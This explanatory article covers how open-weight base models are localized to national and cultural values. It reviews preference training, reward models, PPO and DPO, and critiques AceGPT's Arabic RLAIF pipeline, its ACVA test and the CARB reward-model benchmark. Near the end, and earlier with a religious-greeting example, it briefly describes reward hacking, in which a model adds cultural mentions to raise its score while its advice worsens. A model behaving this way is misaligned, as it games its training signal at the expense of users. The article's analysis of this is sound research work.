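# Local preference data and reward models for aligning foreign base models with national and cultural values

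## What does it mean to re-align a foreign base model with local preferences?

A large language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word across trillions of words of text. Few organizations can afford this. Some that can afford it, including Meta (Llama) and Google (Gemma) in the United States, Alibaba (Qwen) in China and Mistral in France, publish their models' parameters, or weights, so that others can download a model and train it further. The pretrained model they start from is called the base model. Localization is further training that adapts a base model built in one country to the language, culture and values of another.

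Governments, universities and companies have localized models for Arabic, Indonesian, Japanese, Polish and many other languages. Teaching a model to write good Arabic or Thai is a familiar engineering problem. It is harder to say what would make the model's advice and judgments suit the people who speak the language, or how to tell whether they do.

### Why adapt a model instead of training one

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. According to Chavez (2026), in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, the index listed 50 language-model projects in January 2026, and of the 40 that disclosed their method, 17 started from scratch, 19 started from an existing open-weight model, and 4 did both. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Indonesia's Sahabat-AI and Chile's Latam-GPT build on Llama, and Poland's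 PLLuM builds on Mistral's models. By the middle of the year, three-fifths of the foreign base models were American, CNAS (2026) found. Training from scratch is also becoming more common, with CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counting 21 such projects in June 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024.

The main reason to adapt a foreign base model is that it costs much less than training one from scratch. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, compares two models with 70 billion parameters. Apertus, a Swiss public model, took about 6 million GPU-hours and 15 trillion tokens (word pieces) to train from scratch. Singapore's SEA-LION project adapted a Llama model to Southeast Asian languages with 200 billion tokens and about 76,000 GPU-hours, roughly an eightieth of the computing time. It needed so little because Meta had already used several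 million GPU-hours to train the base model. A university could afford to adapt a smaller model. Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai (2026), in *Typhoon-S*, turned a Thai-adapted base model with 8 billion parameters into a working assistant in about two days on eight GPUs. They compare this with the $2.75 million it cost to train OLMo 3, an American model, though that figure covers far more than the final stages of training.

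The other reason is control. Lu and colleagues argue that a government that rents a foreign company's model over the internet may give up its say over how the model treats national history or identity. The company can also change the model or its price without notice. An institution that downloads the weights can run the model on its own machines and decide how to train it further.

How much control this gives is disputed. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, argues that a fine-tuned "national" model keeps the decisive properties of its base: its knowledge, its tokenizer, the opinions it reflects, any hidden flaws, and its license. Anyone who distributes a derivative of Llama 3.1, for instance, must put "Llama" at the start of its name. Câmara founded a company that develops its own language models, and so has an interest in the conclusion. But experiments can test whether the base model's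 opinions persist, and the case for localizing values depends on the answer.

### What counts as a local value

Projects use "local values" to mean several things. These include manners, such as how bluntly to point out a colleague's errors in Thailand, and moral attitudes, such as whether divorce is ever justifiable. They also include religious norms, such as whether a woman may confess her love to a man. In *AceGPT, Localizing Large Language Models in Arabic*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) report that GPT-4 answered this question in English by appealing to changing social norms and in Arabic by appealing to Islamic teaching. Much of what projects call local values is local fact, such as names, dishes, holidays, proverbs and laws.

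Local preference data can mix cultural knowledge with values. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025), a collection of questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, covers five categories: cultural entities, opinions about them, social norms, everyday common sense, and literacy (language, slang and proverbs). Only opinions and norms are values in the ordinary sense, so a model could raise its average score on such a collection substantially just by learning more facts.

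We therefore need to separate cultural knowledge, which is knowing what people in a culture do or believe, from value alignment, which is answering in line with that by default. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a guest at a birthday party who hands the host a wrapped present. In Indonesia, the documented custom is to set the gift aside and open it later. A model has the knowledge if it can pick "set the gift aside" over "open it right away" when told that the party is in Indonesia. It has the alignment if it gives the same advice to an Indonesian host who simply asks what to do with the present, without listing possible answers or mentioning the country.

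Arif and colleagues tested three open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba on 9,261 situations like this one, from 75 countries. When the prompt named the country, the models picked the documented behavior in 76% to 87% of two-option questions but recommended it in only 58% to 75% of free answers. Part of that gap arises because guessing gets half of the two-option questions right. When the prompt didn't name the country, only 40% to 52% of free answers matched the custom. The researchers also stated a false custom in the prompt ("Gifts are opened immediately upon receiving"), and most answers from the Llama and Gemma models followed it. When they blocked the false sentence from influencing the answer inside those two networks, the share of correct answers returned to about its level without the sentence, which shows that the models contained the knowledge but it had not determined their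 answers.

Larger models show a similar gap on attitudes. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated international survey of social, moral, religious and political attitudes. GPT-5.4's own answers in English were on average 0.34 away from those of the country being compared, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. Asking in the local language did not help. When the researchers asked the model to predict how someone from that country would answer, the distance fell to 0.27. So a model can have usable information about a population's attitudes that its own answers don't reflect. Training on examples or judgments may then be enough to make the model use that information. If the model lacks the information, a project has to supply that information through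 more text.

### The starting point is closer to the West

Widely used models already lean towards some cultures' values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave ten American and ten Chinese models a questionnaire on moral priorities and 19 WVS items on whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable. On both surveys, the models answered more like American respondents than Chinese ones, even when the models were built in China. On the WVS items, having a Chinese developer made about a tenth as much difference as the respondents' nationality. Prompting in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, narrowed the gap only slightly. The main WVS comparison excluded five models that refused some items. The moral questionnaire doesn't separate the two nationalities well, because the average Chinese rating was itself slightly closer to individual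 Americans' ratings than to those of individual Chinese respondents, though the models' lean towards the Americans was much stronger.

Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a wider comparison, *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*. They had nine open models, all from 2024 or earlier, answer WVS questions in the role of people from 59 countries. The models matched real answers better for Australia, North America and Europe than for Egypt, Jordan or Iraq. Asked to choose between freedom and security, 90% of Jordanians chose security and 70% of Americans chose freedom. Qwen2.5-72B, playing Jordanians in English, put all of its probability on freedom. When the researchers asked in Arabic, it put 79% on security. Arif and colleagues tested newer models and found that, when no country was named, their advice fitted the customs of five English-speaking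 countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other countries. Naming the country cut this gap to between 7 and 9 points.

The lean has exceptions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) tested an American, a Polish and a Chinese model against survey answers from those three countries and found that none favored its home country. The Chinese model, a small version of Qwen3, did worst of all on Chinese respondents. Having a local developer evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will reflect local attitudes, and this applies to American models too.

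Whether local training can undo the lean depends partly on where it came from. Câmara attributes a model's opinions to its pretraining text, which would make them harder for later training to change. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite earlier work by David Rozado that suggests the lean comes from fine-tuning, because conversational models gave left-leaning answers on political tests while their base versions stayed comparatively neutral. Haslett and colleagues suspect both causes. About half of the text on the web is in English, and the usual aim of making models harmless resembles care, a moral priority that Americans rate far higher than the Chinese respondents did. A political lean is not the same as a national one, so Rozado's result does not settle the question. But if later training did produce much of the lean, different later training has a fair chance of shifting it.

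### The stages at which values can enter

A localization project has up to three stages to work with, and each takes in values in a different form.

Continued pretraining trains the model further to predict the next word in local text, without anyone marking answers as right or wrong. The model picks up vocabulary, facts and whatever local writers take for granted. SEA-LION does this with text in 13 regional languages, according to Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI future through sovereign AI models*. The effect on attitudes appears to be real but small. Jian and colleagues compared Llama 2 with versions further pretrained in one of six languages, and the match with survey answers improved on average for every language. Text in a shared language does not carry the values of one country in particular. For Arabic, the mean gain was about 1.6%, but results ranged from a 1.2% loss in Jordan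 to a 3.4% gain in Morocco.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers, so someone has to decide what a good answer is. That decision may not be made locally, even when the examples are in the local language. For Typhoon-S, Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai assembled 340,000 examples, 40,000 of them for Thai. Some of the Thai prompts were translations of English speakers' questions, and Alibaba's Qwen3 wrote the answers. This was a sensible way to save effort because they were aiming for general competence, but a project meant to instill Thai values would be importing the standard it had set out to replace. Example answers can change a model's behavior. When Arif and colleagues fine-tuned their three models on cases with a false custom in the prompt, the share of answers that kept to the documented custom rose to between 85% and 93%, even for countries absent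 from the training data.

Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). This works well for teaching values because people often find it easier to pick the more fitting of two answers than to write the ideal one. Preference training also teaches the model what to avoid, which imitation does not.

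### From judgments to a changed model

The older route from preference pairs to a changed model runs through a reward model. This is a language model with an added output layer that gives each answer a single number, its score r. Training adjusts the reward model so that chosen answers score higher than rejected ones, by making this quantity small across all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

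The logarithm is natural, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the reward model assigns a probability of σ(0.8) = 0.69 to the choice that was made, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17, and training would adjust the model more strongly to reverse their order.

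The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. A score therefore ranks an answer against others to the same prompt, but does not measure how acceptable the answer is to anyone. The formula contains nothing about culture and is the same for Arab values as for American ones. Everything local about a reward model comes from the preference pairs, through the choice of questions, the answers being compared, and the people who chose between them.

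Developers then use the scores to train the model that users will talk to, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model writes an answer to a prompt and the reward model scores it. If the score is higher than the algorithm's estimate for that prompt, PPO makes the words of that answer more likely in future; if it is lower, PPO makes them less likely. PPO also clips each update, so that once a word's probability has moved by more than a set proportion, often 20%, since the answers were sampled, moving it further in the same direction doesn't improve the training objective. Many small updates can still add up to a large change, so developers usually also subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model's word choices depart from those of the model it started as.

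The penalty is used because a reward model is reliable only for answers like those in its training pairs. For example, if the chosen answers in a set of Arabic pairs happened to open with a religious greeting more often than the rejected ones, optimization without the penalty could produce a model that earns high scores by adding the greeting while giving the same advice as before.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. For each answer it computes a log-ratio: the logarithm of the answer's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under the starting model. A positive log-ratio means that the answer has become more likely than it was at the start. The loss is

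loss = −log σ(β × (log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected))

where β is a constant that the developer sets. Let β be 0.1, and the log-ratios +2 and −3. The chosen answer has become about seven times as likely as it was at the start, and the rejected one has fallen to a twentieth. The difference of 5, times 0.1, gives a margin of 0.5. σ(0.5) is 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. Before training both log-ratios are zero, the probability is 0.5 and the loss 0.69, so the model has made some progress on this pair. A larger β would keep it closer to home: at 0.5, the same shift would already bring the loss down to 0.08 and leave little reason to move further. The starting model thus acts as an anchor in DPO as well, built into the formula instead of added as a penalty.

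KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), a related method, learns from single answers that someone has marked as good or bad, so it needs no pairs. Guo and colleagues found that DPO, KTO and one other variant did about equally well on their cultural questions, so the choice among such methods seems to matter little.

### Where the judgments come from

The source of the judgments matters more, and projects have drawn on people, religious texts and surveys. Guo and colleagues had native speakers rate answers from nine models on a scale of 1 to 10, then paired the highest-rated answer to each question with the lowest. Reviewers can also check answers against scripture or the rulings of religious scholars. Survey responses can serve directly as training examples, as when Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned models on fewer than 1,200 items from the WVS.

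These sources measure different things. Annotators report what a few people find appropriate, a religious text sets out what a tradition prescribes, and a survey records what a population says it believes. In a country where many believers do not follow their texts strictly, a model cannot satisfy all three, so someone has to choose among them.

An AI model often replaces the people who judge the answers. Training on human judgments is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and training on a model's judgments is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The mathematics is identical and AI feedback is much cheaper, which is why Huang and colleagues used GPT-4's choices instead of native speakers' to train AceGPT's reward model. However, the AI judge may share the Western lean that the project wants to correct. Jian and colleagues offer some indirect evidence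 on this. They trained five models on a widely used preference data set, once with human labels and once with labels from a GPT model. Neither version consistently improved the match with survey answers across 59 countries, but the human labels generally worsened it less. The experiment compares judges, but it used a general data set about helpful and harmless answers, so it doesn't show what pairs written for a single country would do.

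## How did AceGPT build a reward model for Arab values, and what did it change?

A team from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia and several institutions in Shenzhen, China, released AceGPT in September 2023. The team described it as the first open Arabic model to go through all three of continued pretraining, SFT and preference training. Huang and colleagues presented the paper at a computational linguistics conference in June 2024. They started from the Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B). Llama 2 and the OpenAI models that helped to train and test AceGPT are now long out of date, but the project is still instructive because the team compared its models with and without the main stages of training.

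Huang and colleagues argued that existing models set their Arabic answers in a Western world. They asked several models 20 open questions, such as "Who are the people we should remember?", and counted how many of the people named had Arabic names. The count was 3 of 25 for Jais, an Arabic-centered model from Abu Dhabi, 12 of 45 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 22 of 56 for GPT-4, and 31 of 62 for the finished AceGPT. Asked about holy books, Jais described only the Bible. The researchers blamed training examples translated from English, which carry over English speakers' names and assumptions. Names indicate where an answer is set, but they are weak evidence of whose values it follows.

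### From Llama 2 to an Arabic assistant

The first stage was continued pretraining. The team trained the 7B model on 19.2 billion tokens of Arabic and 10.8 billion of English, using the English data to preserve what the model had already learned in that language. Because computing time was limited, they trained the 13B model on only 6 billion Arabic tokens and 4 billion English ones.

For SFT, the team collected about 43,000 questions that people had asked in Arabic on Quora and had GPT-4 answer them in Arabic. These questions reflect what Arabic speakers want to know. The places they mention most include Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Morocco, whereas the United States and India come first in Alpaca, a popular English training set. The team also translated the questions from Alpaca and similar sets into Arabic. It asked GPT-4 for new answers instead of translating the English ones because GPT-4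 answered differently in Arabic, as with the question about a woman confessing her love. Almost every answer that AceGPT learned to imitate therefore came from an OpenAI model, even when an Arabic speaker had written the question.

### The preference data

Preference training was meant to bring in the values. The team wanted a reward model that would mimic native speakers' preferences, and built its training data in four steps:

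1. It took 40,000 of the Quora questions again and had the fine-tuned 7B model write two answers to each, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
2. It asked GPT-4 which answer was better. The instruction called for answers that were relevant, accurate, helpful and detailed, and added that a good one "should follow Arabic culture, customs, beliefs, and laws".
3. It asked again with the answers in the opposite order, because GPT-4 picked whichever answer came first about 80% of the time. It kept only the pairs on which GPT-4 chose the same answer both times, about 12,000 of them.
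4. It added 12,000 pairs from three public collections of human judgments in English, to make the reward model more general and to keep AceGPT from merely exploiting GPT-4's tastes.

Asking GPT-4 to judge each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, was a sensible precaution, but consistent choices don't by themselves show that its judgments were meaningful. A judge that ignored the answers and picked the first one at random 80% of the time would still choose the same answer twice in 32% of cases (0.8 × 0.2 for one answer, plus 0.2 × 0.8 for the other), and the team kept about 30% of pairs. GPT-4 was probably not choosing like that. More likely it favored the first answer when the two were close, in which case the filter removed the doubtful pairs and kept the clear ones. The evidence that the remaining pairs are meaningful comes from a check on 800 examples, in which GPT-4's judgments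 had a correlation of 0.84 with people's.

The filter may also have removed some of the most useful answer pairs. GPT-4 would be more likely to give inconsistent verdicts on two answers that are equally competent and differ only in tact or propriety, because they are so close. Both answers also came from the same 7B model, so if that model never produced the answer an Omani or a Tunisian would have thought best, no judge could choose it.

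The team also started the reward model from an existing one, Ziya, a reward model for Chinese and English. According to IDEA-CCNL's *Ziya-LLaMA-7B-Reward*, its developers had trained Ziya on about 44,000 ranked answers, and it had difficulty judging whether factual answers were right. The AceGPT team trained it for two passes over the 24,000 new pairs, then used the resulting scores to train AceGPT with PPO on another 30,000 Quora questions. The team used the same reward model for the 13B version, although all the Arabic pairs were answers from the smaller version.

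### Can a foreign model's judgments be local?

Native speakers supplied the questions and may have helped check 800 examples, but GPT-4 judged the Arabic pairs. Cost was one reason for using GPT-4. Earlier research had also found that AI judgments agreed well with human ones, at least on summaries, and GPT-4 seemed to adjust to Arab norms when the conversation was in Arabic.

That adjustment is a weaker argument for judging than for writing answers, because the paper prints the judge's instruction in English. But the instruction named Arab culture, and naming the country had a large effect in Arif and colleagues' tests. A model that leans towards the West when it gives advice may therefore lean less when told to judge by Arab standards. The best argument for AI feedback in localization is that it can draw out knowledge the judge has but would not use by default.

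The argument works only if GPT-4, the judge, understands the culture correctly, and the correlation of 0.84 does not show that it does. GPT-4 gave one verdict that combined relevance, accuracy, detail and cultural fit. Two answers from a 7B model of 2023 would often differ in plain quality, and American, Chinese and Egyptian readers would mostly agree on which was better. Overall agreement could therefore be high even if agreement were poor on the few pairs where the choice depends on culture. Testing this would require pairs in which both answers are equally accurate and differ only in manners or morals.

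Later studies suggest that agreement has to be measured separately for each community. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared AI judges with representatives of five African communities who rated AI-generated stories. The judges' scores correlated with the representatives' scores at 0.82 to 0.89 for the Luo, but only 0.26 to 0.33 for the amaXhosa. The judges also gave scores in the 60s to stories that Xichangana representatives had rated at 24.5 on average. In *CuBEs* (2026), people from 12 cultures labeled the behavior of AI systems on 11 questions. The majority label was the same in every culture on only one question, and on four questions some cultures' majority labels were the opposite of others'. An AI judge that applies a single standard to those four questions will disagree with the majority in at least one culture, even if it does well on average.

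AI can also draft preference pairs for native speakers to accept or reject. In *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini draft pairs of preferred and discouraged behaviors for 22 Arab League countries from travel guides and similar sources. A team of 40 annotators, two or three per country, then reviewed the test pairs and rejected 15.25% of the English candidates. That rate doesn't carry over to AceGPT, whose pairs were whole answers to users' questions, but it shows how many errors can remain when a model drafts cultural preferences from written sources and no local person checks them.

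AceGPT's reward model is best described as an estimate by GPT-4, an American model, of what Arabs would prefer. The developers did not define "Arabic culture, customs, beliefs, and laws", so the standard depended on how GPT-4 interpreted the phrase. Such an estimate can be accurate, in which case its origin matters little to users, but it still matters to an institution that wants to set the standard itself.

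### ACVA, a test written by GPT-3.5

To measure whether this had worked, Huang and colleagues built a test called Arabic Cultural and Value Alignment (ACVA). They listed topics from books on Arab culture and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write statements on each, about half of them true. The tested model answers yes or no to each statement. One false statement describes the agal, the cord that holds a man's headscarf in place, as a traditional shoe. The full set has about 9,000 statements. Arabic speakers reviewed half of the topics for relevance and correct labels, which produced a "clean" set of about 2,400 statements.

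Despite its name, ACVA is mostly a test of knowledge. Of its 56 topics, 21 are countries, 7 are other civilizations such as Persia and Rome, and 14 are fields like astronomy, calligraphy and history. The remaining 14 concern manners and religion, but many of the statements on those topics are also about facts. GPT-3.5 was asked for data about "the knowledge of Arabic culture and manners". A model could get a perfect score by correctly identifying what Arabs believe, even if it never gave advice consistent with those beliefs.

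Some of the labels are also doubtful. One of the paper's own examples, marked true, is the statement that Arabs bury their dead facing east and facing Mecca and Medina, but Mecca lies to the south of Iraq. Keleg (2025), in *LLM Alignment for the Arabs*, cites the statement that men and women can sit together in cafes in Arab culture, which ACVA marks as false. A model that answered correctly for Beirut or Tunis would be marked wrong. Keleg's other example, marked true, is that Arabs consider Islam an integral part of their cultural identity, which leaves out Arab Christians and nonreligious Arabs. Keleg attributes such labels to assuming a single Arab culture, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they treated the Arab world as a whole.

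A separate problem is that OpenAI's models wrote AceGPT's example answers, judged its preference pairs and wrote the statements in ACVA. If these models shared a mistaken idea of Arab customs, AceGPT could learn the mistake and earn a higher score for it. In *Evaluating Arabic Large Language Models*, a review of more than 40 Arabic tests, Alzubaidi, Alsuwaidi and colleagues (2025) warn that a test written by a model can carry over that model's biases and make evaluation circular.

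ACVA did not stay useful for long. Several of the same researchers tested newer models in Liang, Cai and colleagues (2024), *Alignment at Pre-training! Towards Native Alignment for Arabic LLMs*. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, without added Arabic training, scored 77.49% on the clean set and 76.68% on the full one, close to the 75.61% and 78.62% that Huang and colleagues had reported for the larger AceGPT base model. Hugging Face's *The Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard 2* (2025) dropped ACVA from its public ranking of Arabic models after scores had begun to level off.

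### What moved the ACVA scores

The claim that RLAIF aligned AceGPT with Arab values rests largely on the following F1 scores, which reflect both how often a model wrongly accepts statements and how often it wrongly rejects them. Random guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | How the question was put | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | With solved examples | 51.44% | 65.67% |
| AceGPT after Arabic pretraining | With solved examples | 68.28% | 76.23% |
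| AceGPT after SFT, without RLAIF | Instruction only | 42.48% | 74.18% |
| AceGPT after SFT and RLAIF | Instruction only | 69.53% | 75.02% |

RLAIF raised the 7B model's score by 27 points and the 13B model's by less than one. Huang and colleagues conclude that RLAIF improves alignment with Arab culture and values. They suggest that the smaller model gained more because it had more room to improve, and because the reward model suited it better, since the preference pairs consisted of the 7B model's own answers.

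The scores before RLAIF suggest a simpler explanation, that RLAIF mostly restored performance lost during SFT. The 7B model scored 68.28% after pretraining but only 42.48% after SFT, which is worse than guessing. SFT is unlikely to have changed the model's values on topics such as calligraphy that much. A score that low usually means that a model gives the same answer to nearly every question or fails to answer in the required form. RLAIF then raised the score to 69.53%, close to its level after pretraining. The 13B model lost only two points during SFT, so it had little to recover, and RLAIF raised its score only slightly.

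In this comparison, the base models saw several solved examples before each question, while the chat models got only an instruction, so part of the apparent fall may come from the prompt rather than SFT. In that case, the 7B model still had the knowledge but could not use it without examples until RLAIF taught it to. Under either explanation, the gain came mostly from better use of what the model already knew. PPO is also unlikely to teach new facts, because it only makes some of the model's own answers more probable than others, and here it relied on a reward model derived from one with a known weakness in judging facts.

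An experiment on the SFT data supports this reading. The team fine-tuned models on different mixtures, using 40,000 examples from each source. With Arabic Alpaca alone, the ACVA score was 50.52%. Adding the Quora questions raised it to 65.53%, the best result, which the researchers credit to the questions' local content. Adding Evol-Instruct instead, a set of complex general instructions translated from English, raised it to 61.72%. Adding ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, lowered it to 38.64%, and Huang and colleagues suspect that its Western values were the cause. Evol-Instruct has no obvious connection to Arab values, yet it gave almost three-quarters of the gain from the Quora data, so ACVA scores evidently depend a good deal on how well a model follows instructions in Arabic. The final SFT mixture included all of these sources, including ShareGPT, which may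 be why the 7B model did so badly before RLAIF.

The evidence is stronger that continued pretraining added something. It raised the two base models' ACVA scores by 17 and 11 points, with the same kind of prompt before and after. *AceGPT*, FreedomIntelligence's documentation page for the model, also reports gains on ArabicMMLU, a set of exam questions from Arab countries, from 33.4% to 36.3% for the 7B model and from 36.1% to 46.1% for the 13B. The text taught the models better Arabic and new facts, some of them about culture. Neither test can show how far it changed their values.

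The 13B model's gain of 0.84 points from RLAIF is too small to interpret, because differences in how the researchers ran the test evidently changed scores by several points. Elsewhere, the paper reports the 7B base model's few-shot score as 74.72% on the full set and 70.32% on the clean one, instead of 68.28%.

### What the reward model had learned

Huang and colleagues also tested the reward model directly by giving it the Arabic prompt "Give me a fact about Arab culture, values, and laws" and having it score every ACVA statement as a response. If the reward model had learned something about the culture, true statements should score higher than false ones.

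The reward model generally scored true statements higher than false ones. About 68% of statements scoring above 1 were true, compared with about 45% of those scoring below 0. The model distinguished true statements from false ones better than chance, but not reliably, so it would often have rewarded the wrong statement.

The result also has several possible causes. The prompt asked for a fact, so favoring true statements shows a preference for accuracy, which would be useful in a reward model for any culture. Some of the false statements are clumsy negations, such as one that Arabic medicine is not based on Greek principles, and the reward model may have scored them lower because of their wording. Running the same test on Ziya, the reward model the team started from, would have shown how much the Arabic pairs added.

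The reward model was trained to imitate GPT-4's preference judgments, but on general questions it matched them only loosely. Its scores for different chatbots' answers to 80 translated questions had a correlation of 0.57 with GPT-4's. AceGPT would have inherited any errors in GPT-4's judgments of Arab preferences, as well as the errors the reward model made in imitating those judgments.

### What native speakers noticed

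Three native Arabic speakers compared AceGPT's answers with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same 80 questions, called Arabic Vicuna-80, making 240 judgments for each version of AceGPT.

| Model | Win | Tie | Loss | Win or tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B without RLAIF | 27.5% | 29.2% | 43.3% | 56.7% |
| 7B with RLAIF | 27.5% | 32.9% | 39.6% | 60.4% |
| 13B without RLAIF | 19.6% | 37.5% | 42.9% | 57.1% |
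| 13B with RLAIF | 16.3% | 57.1% | 26.7% | 73.3% |

RLAIF raised the combined share of wins and ties for both models by turning losses into ties. The share of wins stayed the same for the 7B model and fell slightly for the 13B. More ties are a real improvement if they mean that the answers had become equally good, but the judges used ties very differently. For the 7B model with RLAIF, one judge called 79 of the 80 comparisons a tie, and the other two called none a tie. Without RLAIF, a different judge gave 58 of the 70 ties. The 7B model had nine fewer losses out of 240 with RLAIF, which is small compared with these differences between judges. The 13B result is more reliable because all three judges recorded fewer losses with RLAIF (down from 47 to 31, 39 to 31, and 17 to 2).

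GPT-4 graded AceGPT higher than the native speakers did. It rated the 13B model's answers at 95.14% of GPT-3.5's before RLAIF and 100.88% after, which would make AceGPT slightly better than GPT-3.5, but the native speakers judged that it lost to GPT-3.5 more often than it won. GPT-4's grading instructions repeated the requirement to follow Arab culture, customs, beliefs and laws, so AceGPT had already been trained to score well by GPT-4's judgment on nearly the same criteria. The native speakers agreed that AceGPT was far better than Jais. They preferred the 7B model's answers to those of Jais's 13B version in 82.5% of comparisons and Jais's in 10.8%.

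RLAIF thus changed the 7B model's ACVA score the most and hardly moved the 13B model's, yet native speakers saw the clearest difference in the 13B model and hardly any in the 7B. If both tests had measured a shift towards Arab values, they should have shown the larger change in the same model. The 80 questions came from a general English test, so the judges were mostly comparing ordinary helpfulness, which probably did improve in the 13B model. Neither test measured whether AceGPT's advice on marriage, religion or family came closer to what Arabs would want.

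## Can a reward model tell what is appropriate in a given culture?

AceGPT's developers tested their reward model on true and false statements about Arab culture, but this test mostly measured whether the model could recognize facts. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a broader test, the Cultural Awareness Reward modeling Benchmark (CARB), which covers everyday knowledge, values, safety and language in ten cultures. A localization project could use such a test to choose a reward model before paying for a full training run.

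### How CARB works

Each of CARB's 8,576 items has a prompt and four answers, one of which counts as right. A reward model passes an item if it ranks that answer first, so guessing would score 25%. Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds of reward model. Classifier reward models, like AceGPT's, give each answer a number. Generative reward models are general language models, such as GPT-4.1, instructed to compare the answers in writing and name the best.

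The everyday-knowledge items come from reference works such as the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to national customs. GPT-4o turned its English statements into questions and translated them. In one item about Chinese etiquette, the right answer is that tipping is demeaning because it is something a superior does to an inferior, and two of the wrong answers recommend tipping as a sign of respect. The language items use idioms and proverbs. In a Russian example, the right translation uses a Russian proverb about God seeing the truth, while the wrong ones translate the English word for word. The safety items test replies to toxic text, and the value items come from the World Values Survey (WVS).

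For the knowledge and value items, the researchers wanted wrong answers that were fluent and on topic but culturally out of place. To produce the right answers, they gave strong models the correct reference text. To produce the wrong ones, they gave three randomly chosen models a text about a different culture, such as American or Mexican material for a Chinese question, and discarded any answer that resembled the correct reference. They also dropped prompts that two weak models could both handle.

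### The scores and the labels behind them

The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, averaged 76.5%, just ahead of GPT-4.1 at 75.9%. Arabic was the hardest language, with a top score of 70.4%, compared with 85.3% in German. Seven of the ten best reward models were generative, although classifiers did better in English. The best classifier, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, averaged 73.0%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well score higher.

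The leading models did well on safety, mostly scoring around 80%, and worst on values, where their results also varied most between cultures. But the value items are an odd test of appropriateness. In one Japanese example, the model has to play a Japanese person and rate, from 1 to 10, how far science and technology make life healthier, easier and more comfortable. The right answer expresses strong agreement, in line with a typical rating of 8 in the WVS. The wrong answers contain complaints about gadgets and loneliness, and two of them give a rating of 1. Plenty of Japanese people might share those complaints. A reward model passes the item by recognizing the typical survey answer, which is useful knowledge about Japan but doesn't show that the model can tell good advice from bad for a Japanese user.

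The labels for the other domains also have little local evidence behind them. Three student annotators checked 200 items per culture. The researchers gave them the source texts and machine translations into languages they knew, so they were largely checking the answers against a reference work. They agreed on the appropriateness of the right answers 72% of the time and on the errors in the wrong ones 81% of the time, although the paper's main text gives over 80% for both. Some of the leading models' apparent mistakes may therefore come from disputable labels. Like ACVA, CARB groups countries together, using Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan to represent Arabic culture.

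AI models wrote or translated nearly all of the answers, which creates two further problems. Qwen3-235B, the top scorer, wrote some of them, and earlier research has found that language models used as judges rate their own writing more highly. The right answer can also differ from the others in style. In the tipping example, the right answer is GPT-4's translation of a sentence from the Cultural Atlas, while other models composed the three wrong answers from scratch. A reward model could use such differences to pick the right answer even if it had learned nothing about tipping.

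### Does the score depend on content or on surface cues?

Zhang and colleagues tested for shortcuts of this kind by editing right answers and watching how the scores changed. They took 100 everyday-knowledge items each for Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. One of the Chinese answers describes the Chinese as valuing collectivism, family ties and harmony. The researchers made four versions of each answer:

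1. They changed the cultural content but kept the culture's name, so that the Chinese now valued individualism and personal space.
2. They kept the content but removed the culture's name, writing "people" instead of "the Chinese".
3. They translated the answer into another language, such as Spanish, and left the question in Chinese.
4. They rephrased the answer without changing its meaning.

Only the first edit makes the answer wrong, so it should lower the score far more than the other three. It did so for the best of the five classifiers and the best two of the five generative models. The scores of the other seven changed more after the surface edits than after the edit to the content.

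Some of the four edits are better evidence of a fault than others. Someone who asks a question in Chinese and gets a reply in Spanish has reason to be dissatisfied, and an answer that no longer names China may be less clear. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both points. Rephrasing is the cleanest control, and it had the smallest effect. Instead of asking generative models for a verdict, they measured the probability that the model would write the answer itself. That probability would fall when the answer switched to Spanish, even if the model could judge Spanish answers well. The experiment shows that weaker reward models respond too little to cultural content, but it probably exaggerates how much surface features mislead them.

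This weakness matters more in training than in a test, because a model in training tries thousands of answers and learns whatever scores higher. If mentioning Arab tradition raises the score more than giving advice that fits the custom, the model will learn to add such mentions, like the religious greetings in the earlier example, even if its advice gets worse, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

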